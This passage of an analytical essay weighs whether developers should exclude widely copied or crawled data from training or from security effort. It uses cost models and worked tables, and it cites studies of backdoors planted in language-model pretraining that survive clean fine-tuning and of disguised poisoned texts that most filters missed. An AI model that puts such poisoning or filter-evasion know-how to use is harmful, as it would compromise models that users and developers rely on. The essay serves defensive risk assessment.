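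A model that sorts medical scans or answers questions about one company's products doesn't need to know about hobbies and sports, so it may lose little without the web. MixtureVitae provides some evidence for this. In a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens, Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of the dataset at a time and tested the models on school mathematics problems. The model trained on the full dataset scored 47%. The score fell to 41% without the web text, and to 3% without the mathematics, reasoning and instruction examples. Much of this specialised material was AI-written, so it would need its own security checks.

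A narrow dataset can also be small enough to document thoroughly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and published a table listing the provider, year, type and legal basis of each of the 294,369 documents. If one turned out to be bad, a user could look up where it came from. A developer could document a few thousand hospital scans in the same way, and have specialists inspect every one.

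Many narrow language models are built on existing models. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model that reads research articles for evidence. Its developer used only openly licensed articles for the final fine-tuning of the released version, leaving out 1,226 others. But that fine-tuning started from a model already trained on medical abstracts, whose licences the developer had not checked individually. That earlier model was itself built on Qwen3-4B-Base, a general-purpose model.

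A small controlled dataset can protect a scan classifier trained from scratch much better than it can protect a chatbot built on someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes such a model on carefully controlled data could still inherit a backdoor from it, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived fine-tuning on clean data.

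## Should data that cannot be protected be excluded?

Models trained without most of the web, such as Comma, do somewhat worse than ordinary ones, so a developer needs a good reason to exclude data that strangers also hold. One possible reason is that nobody can protect such data. But that could also be a reason to keep using the data and stop spending money on its security.

Hardly anyone seems to defend either policy as a blanket rule. The NSA, for instance, advises organisations to avoid crawled data only if they cannot vet it. But each policy has a short argument for it that sounds reasonable at first.

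### The argument for exclusion from training

1. A model inherits any tampering with its training data.
2. Nobody can protect widely copied data from tampering.
3. Therefore, developers should not train on widely copied data.

Comiter (2019) comes close to stating premise 1 in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a model will inherit any problems in its dataset. In Comiter's example, a security system uses face recognition to admit Alice and reject Bob. If an attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, the system learns to let Bob in.

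Premise 1 is too strong as a general rule. In the 250-document study, 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect on any model, and UCI's wrong values hardly change what a classifier learns from Iris. A defender of the policy can correctly reply that a model *may* inherit tampering, and that developers can't tell in advance how much is harmless. But this weakens the argument, because the decision then depends on how likely tampering is, how much damage it would do and what the data is worth, none of which are part of the argument.

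Premise 2 is true of all widely copied data only if protecting data means controlling every copy, but developers don't train on every copy. The conclusion follows only if developers can't check even their own copy, which is true of live web pages but not of the Iris dataset.

A matching hash doesn't help if the reference copy was bad from the start. Sherman argues that encryption and access controls would likewise fail against backdoors planted through training data, and recommends looking instead to new research on filters and on ways of testing the finished model.

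This reply is correct, but it is not a reason to single out widely copied data, because a private dataset can also be bad from the start. Comiter imagines a country that records the radar signatures of an enemy's aircraft to train a recognition system. Even if the country collected the data itself with sound equipment and stored it securely, the enemy could have altered its aircraft to make the recordings misleading. Having many copies can even make tampering easier to detect. If someone alters the only copy of a private dataset, its owner may have nothing to compare it with, whereas anyone can compare a copy of Iris with the table printed in 1936.

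Excluding data because of who supplied it would make more sense. Sherman advises organisations to find out who is behind each dataset and to avoid suppliers that don't properly vet what they upload. An organisation following that advice could exclude a dataset with three users while allowing one with a million.

### What Comiter says about shared datasets

Comiter discusses shared datasets mainly in a military context. Military datasets are expensive to collect and label, so different branches are under pressure to share them. An enemy who poisons one may affect every system later trained on it, which makes the dataset "a single point of vulnerability".

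Comiter's remedies are narrower than giving up shared data. Organisations should keep a map of which systems used which datasets, so that when a dataset turns out to be bad they know at once what else is at risk. If an adversary may have manipulated the data, the organisation should validate it and remove whatever looks suspect. If someone may have interfered while the data was being labelled or processed, the organisation may need to prepare it again or discard it. Both responses require a reason to doubt the particular dataset beyond the number of people who use it.

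Comiter also sees a drawback in having every company build its own AI system from its own data. A successful attack would spread less easily, but the companies could not pool their money and expertise to prevent one. Replacing public datasets with private ones would probably have a similar drawback. Carlini and colleagues' work on LAION-400M helped everyone who used the dataset, and nobody would have done as much for a thousand private collections.

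Comiter's argument about secrecy is harder for users of public data to answer. An attacker who has a model's training data can train a similar model and use it to search for inputs that fool the original. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign might make a self-driving car's software classify it as a green light. A hash check does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to change the data. Comiter therefore recommends that developers of critical systems not share their data by default. By the same reasoning, they should hesitate to train such systems on data that is already public.

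Secrecy makes this kind of attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Comiter explains that attackers can collect a similar dataset of their own, work from the model's answers, or keep trying. He acknowledges that keeping data secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is fair. Secrecy is probably justified for a weapon despite this drawback, but the public has a strong interest in seeing the data behind software that helps decide who gets bail, one of Comiter's examples.

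### Crawled text

The argument for excluding data from training is strongest for live web pages, because premise 2 holds for them. Graf and colleagues showed that text posted in public comment sections can reach training data, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a website or buy one.

Even here, excluding the data is justified only if the risk outweighs the data's value. The web is the main source of text for a general chatbot, and a strict rule based on who can edit a source would have kept only about 11% of Comma's training mixture. A developer of a narrow medical model might lose very little by leaving the web out, and could do more harm by including it. The two developers could agree on the facts about web poisoning and still reasonably make different choices.

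### The argument for exclusion from protection

1. Security effort is limited.
2. Effort spent on copies that nobody controls is wasted.
3. Therefore, organisations should protect only the data they control.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Lohn proposed a list of critical resources because security engineers lack the time and money to examine everything. But there are many ways to set priorities. Sherman suggests considering how likely an attack is, how bad the consequences would be, what the defence would cost at first and in later years, how quickly the attacker adapts, and whether the weakness can be fixed. Excluding data from protection because its weaknesses cannot be fixed takes only the last of these factors into account.

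There is some formal support for giving up on very exposed data. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a firm that must decide how much to spend on protecting a set of information. They call the probability that an attack would succeed without extra spending *v*, and the probability after spending an amount *z* S(z, v). L is the firm's potential loss, meaning the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The firm should choose the *z* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

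[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, from which the firm subtracts what it spent. Gordon and Loeb show that, under plausible assumptions, the best *z* rises and then falls as the information becomes more vulnerable, because extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. A firm may therefore do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

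Suppose, for example, that a security measure costs $10,000 and squares the probability that an attack succeeds, and that L is $1 million. If the probability is 50%, the measure cuts it to 25% and saves $250,000 on average. If the probability is 99%, the measure cuts it only to 98.01% and saves $9,900 on average, which is less than the measure costs. The firm should buy the measure for the moderately vulnerable data but not for the extremely vulnerable data.

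However, the result depends on how much the spending reduces risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, works through an imaginary manufacturer's choices. If a breach would cost $100 million, the manufacturer spends $4 million on data with a 60% chance of a breach but only $3 million on data with an 80% chance. The more vulnerable data gets less money because it is easier to protect. The first $1 million cuts its risk from 80% to 10%, so further spending has less risk left to remove.

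A fixed public file is more like that second case. Someone who downloads it from an unknown mirror without checking it is badly exposed to tampering, and comparing one hash removes most of that risk with almost no effort. Live web pages may be more like the 99% case, although blocking a few known bad sites still takes little effort.

Gordon and Loeb's model also has limits that matter for public datasets. They compare completely vulnerable information to public information, such as a company's published earnings. That comparison makes sense for secrecy, because published information is no longer secret, but publishing a file doesn't make it certain that someone will alter it. They also state that they did not intend the model to cover public assets or catastrophic losses. The model counts only the firm's own loss, but a bad public dataset can harm many people who had no say in how its maker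 spent money.

### Is effort on other people's copies wasted?

Premise 2 is partly right, since any money UCI spent on hunting down other people's copies of Iris would achieve very little.

A dataset's maker can help people whose copies it doesn't control. A hash takes almost no effort to publish and can be used to check any copy, including those the maker doesn't know about. LAION's cleaned list lets people who downloaded the original remove the suspect links. The evidence suggests that many people won't bother with such measures, since most of the popular download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined could not check hashes even when they existed. Reaching only some users makes these measures less valuable, but they take so little effort that they can still be worthwhile.

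A bigger problem is that the policy may leave the most exposed data unwatched. Suppose the company that trains a customer-service model on its own support records and on web pages faces a 1% chance that someone poisons the records and, independently, a 5% chance that someone poisons the pages. The chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or 5.95%. If the company makes its records perfectly safe and ignores the pages, the chance falls only to 5%. It might then rise, because an attacker would notice that nobody was checking the pages.

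The policy also gives managers a reason to call data unprotectable. A manager who does so no longer has to pay for checks, and nobody will look for evidence that the manager was wrong. UCI's decision to leave its wrong values in place was defensible, but the same decision about a set of medical scans would be alarming, even if a manager could truthfully give the same reason, that copies are everywhere. One safeguard is to require managers to explain in writing which checks they considered and why those checks would not work.

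Defenders of the policy can rightly answer that effort must be ranked somehow, and that any ranking puts something last. A rule based on control is also quick to apply, while estimates of risk take time and may be little better than guesses. But excluding data from protection is different from ranking it last, because nobody would then compare the benefit of protecting it with the benefit of other spending. Under a ranking, the next $50 in the budget can still go to a check on public data if that prevents more harm than spending it on the support records.

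### A worked example

The following example is invented. A company wants to train a model on a public dataset, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone has tampered with it in a harmful way. The company has three options:

- **Do nothing**, and train on the dataset as it is.
- **Check** the dataset for $2,000, which cuts the chance of using bad data tenfold, to 1 in 10,000.
- **Replace** it with clean data for $50,000, which removes the risk.

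The expected cost of each option is its price plus the remaining chance of tampering multiplied by the loss it would cause. If that loss is $10 million, the expected cost of checking is $2,000 + $10,000,000/10,000, or $3,000.

| Loss from tampering | Do nothing | Check | Replace | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $2,000.01 | $50,000 | Do nothing |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 | Check |
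| $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $102,000 | $50,000 | Replace |

The dataset, the attacker and the number of copies are the same in every row, but the best choice changes with the size of the loss. Checking the data becomes worthwhile once the loss exceeds about $2.2 million, and replacing the data becomes cheaper than checking it above $480 million. Excluding the data from training would cost $50,000 in all three cases, which makes sense only in the last. Only in the first case does it make sense to exclude the data from protection, which means doing nothing.

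The table leaves out how the clean data affects the model's performance. If the replacement made the product worse and lost the company $200,000 in sales, replacing would cost $250,000 in total, and checking would be the better choice even with $1 billion at stake.

### If checking works better or worse

The tenfold reduction is the most doubtful assumption, because it means the check catches 90% of harmful tampering. The next table shows the expected cost of checking at other success rates. It leaves out the $100 loss because a $2,000 check could never be worthwhile for a loss that small.

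| Tampering caught | Cost of checking, $10 million loss | Cheapest option | Cost of checking, $1 billion loss | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,000 | Do nothing | $1,002,000 | Replace |
| 50% | $7,000 | Check | $502,000 | Replace |
| 90% | $3,000 | Check | $102,000 | Replace |
| 99% | $2,100 | Check | $12,000 | Check |

With $10 million at stake, a check is worth buying if it catches more than 20% of tampering. With $1 billion at stake, it has to catch more than 95.2% before the company should prefer it to replacement. In both cases, a useless check is worse than none, because the company pays $2,000 and may feel safer than it is.

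For a fixed file, a hash check's success rate depends mostly on when the tampering happened. If 40% of attackers tampered with the file before the maker computed the hash, the check would catch the other 60%. Investigating where the data came from might catch some of those the check missed.

With crawled text, the company has to rely on filters, and their success depends on how carefully the attacker disguises the poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers made poisoned texts that gave a language model a harmless hidden behaviour, which a dataset's owner could use to find out whether someone had trained on their data. A publicly available quality classifier rated all the poisoned texts as low quality, so discarding low-quality text would have removed them all. But the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts. In the test of crowdsourced fine-tuning data, where the poison read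 like ordinary material, most of the filters found none of it. A company that assumed 90% because of the first result could be badly wrong about a skilled attacker.

Besides costing money, a strict hash check can discard harmless pictures, as it did with Conceptual Captions 3M. The company then has to replace them or accept a smaller dataset.

The replacement data may also have been tampered with. With $1 billion at stake, replacing the data is better than the original 90% check only if the chance of tampering with the replacement is below about 1 in 19,000. That standard is hard to meet, because a company that pays a contractor $50,000 for new data has to consider who the contractor's labellers are and can't compare the result with anyone else's copy.

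The 1-in-1,000 chance is also a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion were at stake, checking would cost $3,000 on average, doing nothing would cost $10,000, and replacing would still cost $50,000, so the company should check. Nobody has a reliable figure for real datasets. Carlini and colleagues found no confirmed attack in the image lists they searched, but one of those searches could easily have missed a small attack.

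### Whose loss counts

A company might reasonably pay more than the table suggests to avoid a $1 billion loss. Expected costs equate a tiny chance of ruin with a modest certain expense, which Gordon and Loeb consider unrealistic for catastrophic losses. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it might pay for replacement even when checking is cheaper on average.

The opposite problem arises when other people bear the loss. Suppose tampering would cost the company $1 million and its customers $9 million. Counting only its own loss, the company expects to lose $1,000 by doing nothing and $2,100 by checking, so it does nothing. When customers' losses are included, the expected cost is $10,000 for doing nothing and $3,000 for checking. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version of Gordon and Loeb's model that adds other people's costs to the firm's own, but a firm has little reason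 to use it unless a law, a contract or the threat of a lawsuit makes it pay for those costs. Makers of public datasets have even less reason, because many give the data away and never find out who used it.

### Grading by stakes and verifiability

An alternative to both policies is to grade each use of a dataset by how much harm a bad copy could do and whether the user can verify their copy. The table gives a simple version.

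| Stakes | User can verify the copy | User cannot verify the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Use it, and compare hashes if that is easy. Example: Iris in a statistics class | Use it and record the source. Example: web pages in a student's language model |
| High | Verify it, investigate its origin, then use it. Example: a published set of scans for a diagnostic model | Replace it, or screen it and limit what the model may do. Example: web pages for a model that gives medical advice |

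Comiter proposes something similar for whole AI systems, a "suitability test" done before building one. The test covers the value the system would add, how easy it would be to attack, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and whether there are alternatives. The result can be anything from full automation to no AI, including a system that people supervise. This adds an option missing from both exclusion policies, which is to keep the imperfect data and give the model less power. The same backdoor can do less damage in a tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor than in one that prescribes drugs by itself, provided the doctor actually checks the suggestions.

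Comiter applies the test to a social network that wants to filter out extremist posts automatically. Attackers could fool the filter, but at worst the network would be no better off than without one, and there are too many posts for people to review by hand. Comiter concludes that the filter is worth using, with regular human audits. This seems right, but the worst case is only that mild if the network keeps its other defences. If it dismissed its moderators because it trusted the filter, a successful attack would leave it worse off than before it had the filter.

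Grading relies on people to estimate the stakes, and a team that wants to use a dataset has an incentive to understate them, just as a manager who wants to save money has an incentive to call data unprotectable. A blanket rule is easier to audit because an inspector only has to check whether a forbidden dataset is present. Regulators could require outside review where a failure might injure people. Comiter similarly wants security compliance to be compulsory for high-risk uses of AI and optional for the rest.

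The use of a dataset can also change after it has been graded. A student might train a scan classifier on an unverified dataset, correctly grade the project as low-stakes and post the model online, where a clinic downloads it two years later. The student's grade would be wrong for the clinic, so each use should have its own grade, rather than each dataset or model. The clinic has to grade the data again, which it can do only if the student recorded which version they used. Comiter's map of shared datasets would help inside one organisation, but nobody keeps such a map for everything people download from the internet.

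General-purpose models are the hardest case because they have no single use. The same chatbot may write a birthday poem and then answer a question about a child's dose of medicine. If its developer grades the training data by the most dangerous use, nearly all crawled text is unacceptable and is in effect excluded from training. If the developer grades by the typical use, the stakes look low and the dangerous uses get too little attention. Even if only one answer in 10,000 concerned a drug dose, a chatbot that gave 10 million answers a day would give 1,000 answers about drug doses daily.

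A more workable approach is to divide the job between the model's developer and anyone who builds a medical product on the model. The developer screens the crawled text as well as it can and publishes what it did. The product's builder grades the medical use separately and adds protection for it, such as checking each answer against a medical database. This leaves a gap, because people also ask general chatbots medical questions. Only the developer can add protection there, and it has to decide which of countless possible uses deserve it.
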